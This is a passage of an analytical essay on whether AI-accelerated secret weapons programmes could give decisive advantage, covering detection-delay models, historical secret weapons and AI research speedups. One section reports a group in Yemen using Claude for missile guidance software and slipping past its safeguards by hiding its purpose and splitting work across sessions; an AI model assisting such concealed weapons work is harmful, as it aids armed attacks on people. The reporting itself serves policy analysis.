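Faster research makes a given delay more harmful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which slower research helps the defender. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the attacker wins by one unit of time. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer but leave the lag unchanged, the defence is ready 24 units early. Suppose instead that AI halves both the attack time and the defence time in the 30-day example. The attack then takes 15 days, and the defence is also ready on day 15, even with no secrecy. The defender has lost its five-day margin, and the attacker can win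 by hiding the work for a single day. AI that speeds up attack and defence equally can therefore favour the attacker, unless it also speeds up detection and catching up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition for two states that have agreed to pause AI development. If the trailing state secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only if it detects the breach and restarts its own programme before the trailing state catches up, or if the pause ends first. In Gan's main example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 8.61 months a year later, because computing power keeps growing while the leader's AI does not improve. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at first but too slow a year later. If the trailing state had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start.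 These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they show how the time available for detection can shrink while the visible gap between two states stays the same.

Gan also finds that inspection can deter cheating even when it is unreliable. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, undetected cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. With a 32% chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a state that weighs the payoffs gains nothing by it. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the same monitoring may give little protection against a reckless government.

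Nuclear inspectors already compare detection time with something like attack time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks |
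| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match these estimates. In the extended model, taking that long to detect a program would use up most of the attack time and leave little for a response. The defender has some slack because the estimates leave out transport and final assembly, and because the agency relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. AI weapons research has no comparable table of estimates, so inspectors would not know how quickly they had to detect it.

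A lead gained in secret can also outlast its discovery. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that hold their progress to the pace of safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm sees the other's capabilities only after a lag L, when new models come into use. If safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. With a lag of six months and g at one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The lead persists after the rival discovers it because both firms then race equally fast. Revealing internal progress earlier would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

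Faster detection doesn't always make restraint easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that would each stop racing if the other did. If each firm learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever. But a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

### What the secret is about

A single detection delay doesn't capture some important differences in what people know about a programme. Everyone may know that it exists without knowing how close it is to a weapon, or may know what the weapon does without knowing how it works.

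| What is secret | What the defender lacks | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| That the programme exists | A reason to begin | Maintain general defences |
| How far it has got | A deadline | Begin at once in case time is short |
| How the weapon works | A design for a specific defence | Disperse, isolate systems, look for the method |
| Who used it | Someone to retaliate against | Limit the damage and prepare for a repeat |

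Hiding a programme's existence adds directly to the detection delay. In cyber conflict, even an attack that has already happened may remain secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an earlier cyberattack had compromised it. Such a state would overestimate its own strength during the confrontation.

When only the weapon programme's progress is secret, the defender can start immediately but may choose the wrong defence. If it believes it has a year, it may reject a crude defence that takes 20 days and begin a better one that takes six months.

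Some weapons stop working once the other side understands them. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the owner's trade-off between revealing them for political advantage and concealing them to keep them useful in war.

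A defender may not need to know how an attack works if the vulnerable system can be replaced. For example, network operators could act on Anthropic and OpenAI's warning about cryptography by adopting the newer standards, without understanding the weaknesses. Such a warning is much less useful when every defence has to be tailored to the particular weapon.

Hiding the attacker's identity matters mainly after the attack, when it makes retaliation difficult and may leave the attacker free to strike again. It doesn't delay a vaccine or a software repair.

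How long any of these secrets lasts depends on how well the developer hides it and how well others search for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) expresses this balance as an index, the proliferator's ability to evade detection minus the international community's ability to detect. A positive value means that a hidden programme is more likely to succeed. But the index does not estimate how long the programme will stay hidden, and in the 30-day example the result depends on whether the secret lasts four days or six.

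### Defences that do not wait for detection

Premise 2 is weakest where a defender can protect itself without knowing about the weapon. If a general defence is already in place, a delay in detecting the weapon doesn't matter, so hiding the programme gains the attacker no time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein in effect assume such defences, since in their version with many AIs a completed defence wards off attacks from every source. How realistic this is depends on the threat.

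Hendrycks and colleagues name "capable AI hackers and virologists" as the danger from AI proliferation. Software has fairly good general defences. Backups, manual controls and air gaps limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, and some programming languages prevent whole classes of error. But a patch repairs a particular flaw, so somebody has to find that flaw first. Services that must stay connected to the internet, such as online banking, can't use air gaps, so they depend more on patches.

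The defences that would end an outbreak caused by a biological weapon are mostly specific to the pathogen. Scientists in China published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine that December. This was very fast for a vaccine, but far too slow to stop the virus from spreading around the world. Respirators and air filters work against many kinds of airborne pathogen. Filters can run all the time, but few people will wear a respirator until they know that something is wrong. A pathogen released in secret could therefore spread for days before people put on respirators, although they would not need to know which pathogen it was.

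Physical weapons vary most. Dispersal and hardening help against many kinds of explosive, and retaliation can deter an attacker whatever weapon it uses, if the victim can identify the attacker. No general defence would protect a city from a large nuclear missile attack. A secret method of finding submarines would also be hard to counter directly, because a navy has to know whether noise, heat or the wake gives its boats away before it can hide the right signal. It can reduce the risk by keeping other nuclear forces that the same method would not expose. If only the attacker understood the science behind a weapon, nobody else could say in advance which protections would work.

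Secrecy can help an attacker even against a general defence. Many precautions are visible, so the attacker can study them and choose a weapon that gets past them. The defender can't test its precautions against a weapon it has never seen. The attacker gains less from this against simple physical barriers than against complicated systems. An air gap is hard to get around even for an attacker who knows about it, but software that looks for suspicious behaviour may fail against an attacker who has practised on a copy of it.

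A general defence can help even if it doesn't stop the attack. In the 30-day example with a 10-day detection delay, the specific defence is five days late. Precautions that delayed the attacker by six days would let the defender finish in time. So would preparations that cut six days from the defence time, such as keeping vaccine factories or software repair teams on standby. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend getting this kind of head start by using AI to find and repair software flaws before anyone attacks. A government can't prepare this way for every conceivable weapon, so it has to guess which ones are likely, and secrecy raises the chance that it guesses wrong.

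## What past secret weapons programmes achieved

Past programmes offer some evidence of how long a secret programme stays hidden and how soon rivals respond, but the record is short because governments rarely hid new weapons before about 1900. The nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie writes in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* that, in the nineteenth century, a London engineering weekly printed detailed drawings of the latest naval guns, and the German arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from the main powers to its testing ground. Britain built the battleship Dreadnought under secrecy in 1906, and by the First World War every major power kept its new weapons secret.

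Four later programmes stayed hidden for years from an enemy, a treaty partner or the public: the American atomic bomb, German nerve agents, Soviet biological weapons and a Japanese torpedo. None of them gave its owner lasting dominance. The reasons differ, and some are more likely than others to apply to AI.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States, with British and Canadian help, developed the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion. More than 90% of the money went on factories and nuclear material, and less than 10% on developing and producing the bombs. Most workers did not know what they were helping to make, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima that August presented Japan with a fait accompli, because the balance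 of power had already changed by the time Japan found out.

The Soviet Union knew far more. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a programme. Spies then supplied details. According to *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), Soviet scientists knew about plutonium by early 1943, and at least two Soviet spies were in place at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory by January 1945. One of them, Theodore Hall, was 19 and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

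The American monopoly nevertheless lasted for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In the timing model's terms, the lag was long despite a short detection delay, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry in a country that the war had devastated. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected a monopoly of at least twenty years. Scientists at Los Alamos came much closer when they warned in September 1945 that other countries could probably build a bomb within a few years, since the project had needed no new fundamental principles.

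Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its first atomic bomb, though Brodie doubted that anyone would ever know. Brodie thought the most important secret about the bomb was that it existed, which the United States revealed by using it. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later, in November 1955. Brow puts the gap at only nine months by counting a 1953 Soviet device, which had a different and much less powerful design.

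Four years as the only nuclear power gave the United States influence but not control. One reason was that it had very few bombs. It dropped the only two in existence on Japan, and had about fifty by the middle of 1948. In 1949 an American military review, the Harmon report, concluded that dropping the planned number of bombs on Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender, nor seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Brow credits the bomb with offsetting the much larger Soviet army, and quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz's judgement that it gave Truman the confidence not to abandon Europe. This was a large benefit, but well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

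The United States kept its lead in numbers for longer. In 1960 it had 3,127 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 354. By then the lead mattered less, because a small fraction of the Soviet warheads could have destroyed the largest American cities.

### German nerve agents

Germany also had a monopoly, on nerve agents, and never used them. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the nerve agent tabun by accident while looking for new insecticides. Two years later his group found sarin, which is more toxic. The German army classified the work, and a factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun between 1942 and 1945. The Allies did not understand what Germany had until April 1945, when their troops opened captured ammunition stores. A German chemist taken prisoner in Tunisia had told British interrogators about the new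 gas two years earlier, but the report had little effect.

In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, an IG Farben manager who oversaw nerve agent production, whether the Allies also had tabun. Ambros said they probably did, because related chemicals had appeared in scientific papers and patents for decades. German experts had also noticed that such chemicals had disappeared from American journals, and they wrongly took this as a sign that the United States was working on nerve agents. By most accounts, the chemicals had disappeared because the United States was keeping the insecticide DDT secret. The year before, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had correctly inferred from a similar absence of papers on nuclear fission that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

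This mistake was only part of the reason for German restraint. The Allies had large stocks of older gases such as mustard gas, Churchill had publicly threatened to use them in retaliation, and Germany was losing control of the air over its own cities. German leaders would have had good reason to hold back even if they had known for certain that the Allies had no nerve agents. Using nerve agents also risked showing the enemy a weapon it could copy, and the same fear delayed the use of radar-jamming foil, according to the Armed Forces Journal.

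Tabun might still have made a difference if Germany had used it at the right moment. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops on D-Day, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold there. The case is therefore weak evidence that secret weapons achieve little, and better evidence that secrecy can discourage a country from using its own secret weapons. German leaders knew no more about Allied laboratories than the Allies knew about theirs, and this uncertainty discouraged an attack, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

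After the war the victors took over the stocks, the equipment and many of the chemists. The United States was making sarin in quantity by the early 1950s. Iraq used nerve agents in the 1980s, and in 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The technology took almost sixty years to pass from one government to a private group.

### Biopreparat

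In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Two years later it created Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian producer of medicines. There, 30,000 to 40,000 people worked on biological weapons in research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could also serve civilian purposes. It was the largest biological weapons programme any country is known to have had, and it grew while the treaty was in force.

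The Soviet programme came closest to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The plant belonged to the army's part of the programme, not to Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident within a year, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and outside investigators could not trace the anthrax to the plant until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

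In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their inspectors first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, fifteen months after the defection, so the Soviets had plenty of time to prepare. Kanatjan Alibekov, the programme's second most senior scientist, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation the same year, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

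For fifteen years, then, Western governments had no reason to prepare for most of what Biopreparat was developing. A general defence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, protected their countries. This protection depended on the victim's ability to tell an attack from a natural outbreak, and after Sverdlovsk outsiders argued for more than a decade about the cause of an outbreak whose date and place they knew. The Soviet Union gained nothing visible from the programme. It could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it never fought the war it was preparing for. Alibekov later said that Soviet scientists believed the United States was still running its own programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969.

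### The Type 93 torpedo

Japan did use its secret weapon, the Type 93 torpedo, which American historians later named the Long Lance. It entered service in 1933 after work that Brodie traces to 1922. It could travel 22 kilometres at about 50 knots, roughly four times as far as an American destroyer's torpedo at a similar speed. In 1940 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported what an informant had told him about it. The US Navy's ordnance experts dismissed the report because they did not believe Japan could have solved a problem that had defeated American and British engineers.

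The torpedo helped Japan win the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942. One night that November, off Guadalcanal, eight Japanese destroyers sank one American heavy cruiser and crippled three more. *Fleet Tactics and Naval Operations*, a textbook quoted in Isegoria's *Many people in this country believe secret weapons are proper public news* (2026), says that in the summer of 1943 the US Navy still did not know exactly what the weapon was. American forces had recovered one on Guadalcanal, but word of its range reached commanders slowly.

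The US Navy eventually countered Japan's Type 93 torpedo by changing its tactics. In August 1943, at the Battle of Vella Gulf, American destroyers found a Japanese force by radar at night, fired torpedoes before the Japanese saw them, and sank three of the four ships, losing none of their own. They did this without a torpedo as good as the Type 93 or a full understanding of it. The navy had shelved its own long-range torpedo in 1941. It revived the project around 1944, after learning more about the Type 93, and built about 450 torpedoes, too late to matter. Japan had kept the Type 93 secret for most of a decade. This gave it an advantage in night battles for about eighteen months, and it lost the war for other reasons.

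### Long secrets and small effects

| Programme | Years hidden | Years until a counter or copy | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | About 3 from Japan, almost none from the Soviet Union | 4, to the first Soviet test | Helped to end a war that Japan was already losing, but brought no lasting dominance |
| German nerve agents | About 8 | About 8 after their capture, to American mass production | None, because Germany did not use them |
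| Biopreparat | About 15 | No specific counter while hidden; inspections began 15 months after the defection | None visible |
| Type 93 torpedo | About 9 in service | About 1.5 after its first big battle | Several victories in a lost war |

The secrets that lasted longest did not have the largest effects. The bomb changed the most, and it was the one that its owner's main rival knew about from the start. Hiding a large programme for years is clearly possible, so the record gives some support to premise 4, but much less to the idea that a hidden weapon will be decisive.

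In all four cases somebody outside the programme had a clue well before the secret was out. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) likewise found that victims repeatedly failed to act on unmistakable warnings. Stalin, for example, had ample notice of the German invasion of 1941 but avoided defensive measures that might look provocative. Michael Handel, an early scholar of surprise in war, cited a similar argument about technology by Zeev Bonen, a former head of Israel's weapons development authority. Bonen thought that technological surprise "out of the blue" was rare if not impossible, and that the problem was usually that leaders did not accept what their intelligence services told them. The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, shocked Americans in 1957 although Soviet officials had announced it in advance.

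A report that nobody believes should not count as the end of the detection delay. Betts, as quoted in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, defines strategic surprise as the victim's failure to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". The first warning about the Type 93 torpedo came in 1940, but an effective response came only in 1943. Better spying would not have shortened that gap much, because the problem was disbelief.

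A new weapon's effect tends to fade once it is in use. Cancian (2018), in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, concludes that technological surprise does not by itself win wars between great powers. Japan's Zero fighter dominated the air for about a year, until the Allies had better tactics and aircraft. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, studied four long-range weapons that Russia first used in Ukraine and found that analysts had misjudged all of them, expecting too much of hypersonic missiles and too little of glide bombs. After seeing the weapons in action, analysts came to regard all four as useful but ordinary. Poison gas followed the same pattern in the First World War. Both Cancian and Tracy make an exception for nuclear weapons, and even one exception is serious for Herd's argument.

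Radar may be a partial exception as well. Germany had its own radar in 1940, and German officers knew that Britain was experimenting with it. They missed how the British had combined radar stations, control rooms and fighter squadrons into one system, which helped to win the Battle of Britain. The textbook that Isegoria quotes makes a similar point about land warfare, where surprise technology has never won a war alone but has done so together with new tactics. A new way of using familiar equipment may be easier to hide than a new machine, since it may leave little for a spy to photograph.

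### Why some monopolies last longer

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on whether others can pay for it and reorganise their armed forces to use it. Expensive innovations therefore tend to favour rich and powerful states. Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive, but Brow notes that they require relatively little reorganisation because a government can keep them outside its normal military command. The Soviet Union could pay for the bomb if it made it a priority, and Groves misjudged how willing Stalin was to do so.

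Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, gave the United States a much longer lead. Brow dates it from the mid-1980s to about 2002. Strict secrecy helped, but the lead lasted more than a decade after the United States revealed its stealth fighter in 1988, mainly because the Soviet Union, the rival best able to respond, collapsed. How long a monopoly lasts therefore depends at least as much on how capable the rivals are as on secrecy. A holder of advanced AI with a capable rival a few months behind would be in a worse position than the United States was in either 1945 or 1988.

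### The secrets nobody knows about

The four cases are a biased sample. Researchers know about the German and Japanese programmes because both countries lost the war and the victors seized their factories and questioned their engineers. They know about Biopreparat because of defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Other secrets came out by accident, such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which spread beyond the Iranian centrifuges it was meant to damage. States that neither lost a war nor collapsed have kept their files closed more successfully. Governments can also believe in programmes that do not exist, as the American and British governments did with Iraq in 2003.

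Programmes that are still secret are missing from the historical record, which makes secrets seem to last less time than they do. Suppose ten programmes begin in the same year, and five leak after 5 years and five after 50. A historian writing 30 years after the start would know only about the first five and would put the average at 5 years, when the true average is 27.5. There is also some bias the other way, because a programme that leaks within weeks is unlikely to become a famous example of secrecy. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so the table's range of 3 to 15 years is a poor guide to how long a well-run programme could stay hidden.

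The finding that secret weapons seldom decide wars is more robust, since a weapon that won a war outright would be hard to overlook, but secrecy could still distort it. Until 1974, Britain hid the fact that it had broken Germany's main wartime ciphers, so for almost thirty years historians explained Allied successes without it. Codebreaking is an intelligence method, not a weapon, and the Allies had other large advantages, but the case shows that histories can miss a secret that affected a war. It is also the past secret that most resembles the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

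### When AI would break the pattern

Past programmes would be a poor guide to AI if the limits on earlier weapons no longer applied. One of these limits was slow production. The United States had two bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union had four years to catch up while the American stockpile grew. An owner who could go from the first working weapon to thousands before anyone noticed would not give rivals that time. Software can already be copied that quickly, but physical weapons would need something like Herd's self-replicating factories.

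Another was time to adapt. The US Navy had eighteen months of defeats and victories to learn how to fight the Type 93. An attack that decided a war in a few days would leave no time for this. The textbook on fleet tactics suggests that surprise technology is more likely to be decisive at sea than on land because there are fewer big battles, and a war with only one battle would be the extreme case. Even when victims have time, the National Academies warn that they can rush their work on countermeasures after a technological surprise, which makes mistakes more likely.

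A short war is also risky for the attacker, because new weapons often fail at first. American torpedoes had several faults at the start of the Second World War, and the navy took years to admit and correct them. According to the same textbook, a weapon usually needs three or four generations of hardware to reach its full potential, and designers can't perfect one without practising with it. A secret AI weapon would have to work at full scale the first time, against an enemy it had never been tested on. If AI can find such faults through simulation or small hidden trials, past failures are a poor guide to how the weapon would perform. Otherwise, the attacker, like a state planning to disarm a nuclear rival, must succeed at the first attempt without a full test.

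Restraint also mattered, as Germany held back its nerve agents and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. But two decisions by particular leaders, under particular threats of retaliation, are little evidence of how dozens of future holders would behave. Also, not every AI programme would need tens of thousands of workers, any of whom might expose it as insiders exposed the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat.

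AI could also shorten a monopoly on a new weapon. Stolen designs saved the Soviet Union some time, but copying the bomb still took four years, mostly because the Soviets had to build the factories. Someone who stole the AI model behind a new weapon and already had enough chips could start running the model the same day.

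## How far AI speeds up weapons development

Running an advanced AI model is only the start of making a weapon, which has to go through five stages before it is useful. Discovery means finding something to exploit, such as a software flaw or a new physical effect. In design, engineers turn the discovery into a plan for a working weapon. They then test the weapon, produce as much of it as they need and deploy it, which includes training its users. Premise 3, that AI can develop a weapon quickly, is true only if all five stages are quick.

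AI speeds up some stages much more than others, and the slow ones then take up most of the time. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The stages that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a weapons programme can go, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A five-year programme might have a year of discovery, a year of design, 18 months of testing, a year of production and six months of deployment. If AI makes discovery and design ten times faster, those two years shrink to about ten weeks. The whole programme still takes about 38 months, so it is only 1.6 times as fast, and making discovery and design instant would save only another ten weeks. AI can speed up the development of malicious software more because nearly all the work happens on computers. If AI makes 90%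 of the work in a ten-month project ten times faster, the project takes less than two months.

In practice the stages overlap, because a failed test sends engineers back to the design. Suppose a missile needs ten rounds of work, each with four weeks of redesign and four weeks to prepare and run a trial, for a total of 80 weeks. An AI that redesigned the missile instantly would cut the total to 40 weeks. An AI whose simulations were good enough to reduce the ten rounds to two would cut it to 16, even if each round took as long as before. For physical weapons, how fast AI can design may therefore matter less than how many real trials it can eliminate.

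### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The best recent example of AI making an offensive discovery comes from cryptography. Secure internet connections depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. Quantum computers, which can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, may one day solve some of them. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

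*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes two separate AI findings about cryptography that became public within a week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, nevertheless told their operators to move to the post-quantum standards faster. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography already in use.

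Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on Thursday that these discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's Monday announcement. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told journalists that there was a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

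Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December that the NSA had been referring to the weaknesses their researchers had found. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed but were not publicly known. The companies withheld their methods and consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

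An attacker with such models would have had a head start, because the public knew nothing until that week. The two separate discoveries suggest that models gain this ability once they reach a certain level, so the first developer with such a model may have the ability to itself only for about as long as its lead in AI lasts. However, both companies are American, have very strong models, and were deliberately testing what those models could do in cryptography. Their success is weak evidence about how soon a less advanced laboratory could do the same. The companies expect others to follow, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

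Discovery is also only the first of the five stages. Three US agencies said the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat", and Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit them. Neither company has disclosed how much computing power or further engineering a real attack would take. The findings are therefore good evidence that AI speeds up discovery, but not that anyone has a usable weapon.

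The newly found weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The defenders were lucky that these standards already existed, because otherwise they would first have had to invent a replacement. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

Even with the standards ready, replacing the old cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, had planned to take several years to move their own systems. They now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with the critical systems done earlier. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The NSA advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Some of the damage may be impossible to undo,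 because new encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

### How fast AI does research

The cryptography findings are striking, but they are only one episode. Broader measurements of AI's research ability come mostly from the AI companies themselves. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% seven months later. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

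Agents finish 35% of the longer tasks. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, they would finish about 21%, so length is less of an obstacle than this calculation suggests. Agents may do better than that because researchers hand over only the long tasks they expect them to manage. OpenAI also changed its mix of tasks during the year, so part of the improvement may come from people getting better at choosing what to delegate.

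In September, according to an OpenAI statement reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), the company's agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time is a poor measure of useful output. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Discovery, like other work in AI research, may therefore be starting to shift from people to machines.

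Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. It estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used in this estimate, which is a reason for caution.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

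Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, so the 80% is a judgement. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

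In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned METR's estimate into forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. At that rate, six months bring about as much progress as ten months would without AI, so a six-month lead means a larger gap in ability than it used to.

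All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment was the biggest influence on these forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either AI has advanced much faster than they expected or METR's estimate is too high. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February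 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the trained model too.

Even if the forecasts are right, they do not apply directly to weapons. AI is unusually well suited to AI research because the experiments run on computers and produce numerical results. A superhuman AI researcher could improve models very quickly and still have to wait for a rocket motor to be built. The group equates AI that outperforms top experts with the automation of all white-collar work, but white-collar work excludes much of what happens on test ranges and in factories.

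### Missile software in Yemen

In September 2026, Anthropic made public a case that shows what today's AI contributes to a physical weapon. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of a group in northern Yemen with three programmes for guided rockets and missiles, including a long-range ballistic missile. The Iran-backed Houthi rebels control that territory, according to *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

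The group used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The group did test-fire a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude to work out why.

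That return fits the calculation about rounds of testing. AI let the group start on the next version almost at once, but the group still had to build and launch a rocket to find out whether the last version worked. How much AI added is harder to judge. A commenter on Schneier's blog argued that student rocket clubs do similar work and that plenty of suitable software is already free to download. If so, Claude mostly saved the group from having to find engineers. That would matter a good deal to a small group that has trouble recruiting, but little to a large state that already employs engineers.

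Errors can be easier to find and correct in mathematics than in weapons development. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. These corrections cost almost nothing. A sign error in guidance software may stay hidden until the rocket flies, and can then destroy the rocket.

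### Procurement, production and integration

Rendall and colleagues, citing Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, report that sceptics of rapid change argue that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, and that people must then integrate the results into practice. They raise this as a limit on economic growth, but it applies at least as well to weapons. An air force that receives a new aircraft needs pilots, mechanics, spare parts and tactics for using it.

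Other researchers expect much faster change. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These predictions are about AI more capable than today's, and they cover technology in general. A tenfold average speedup could include a hundredfold speedup in software and almost none in metalworking.

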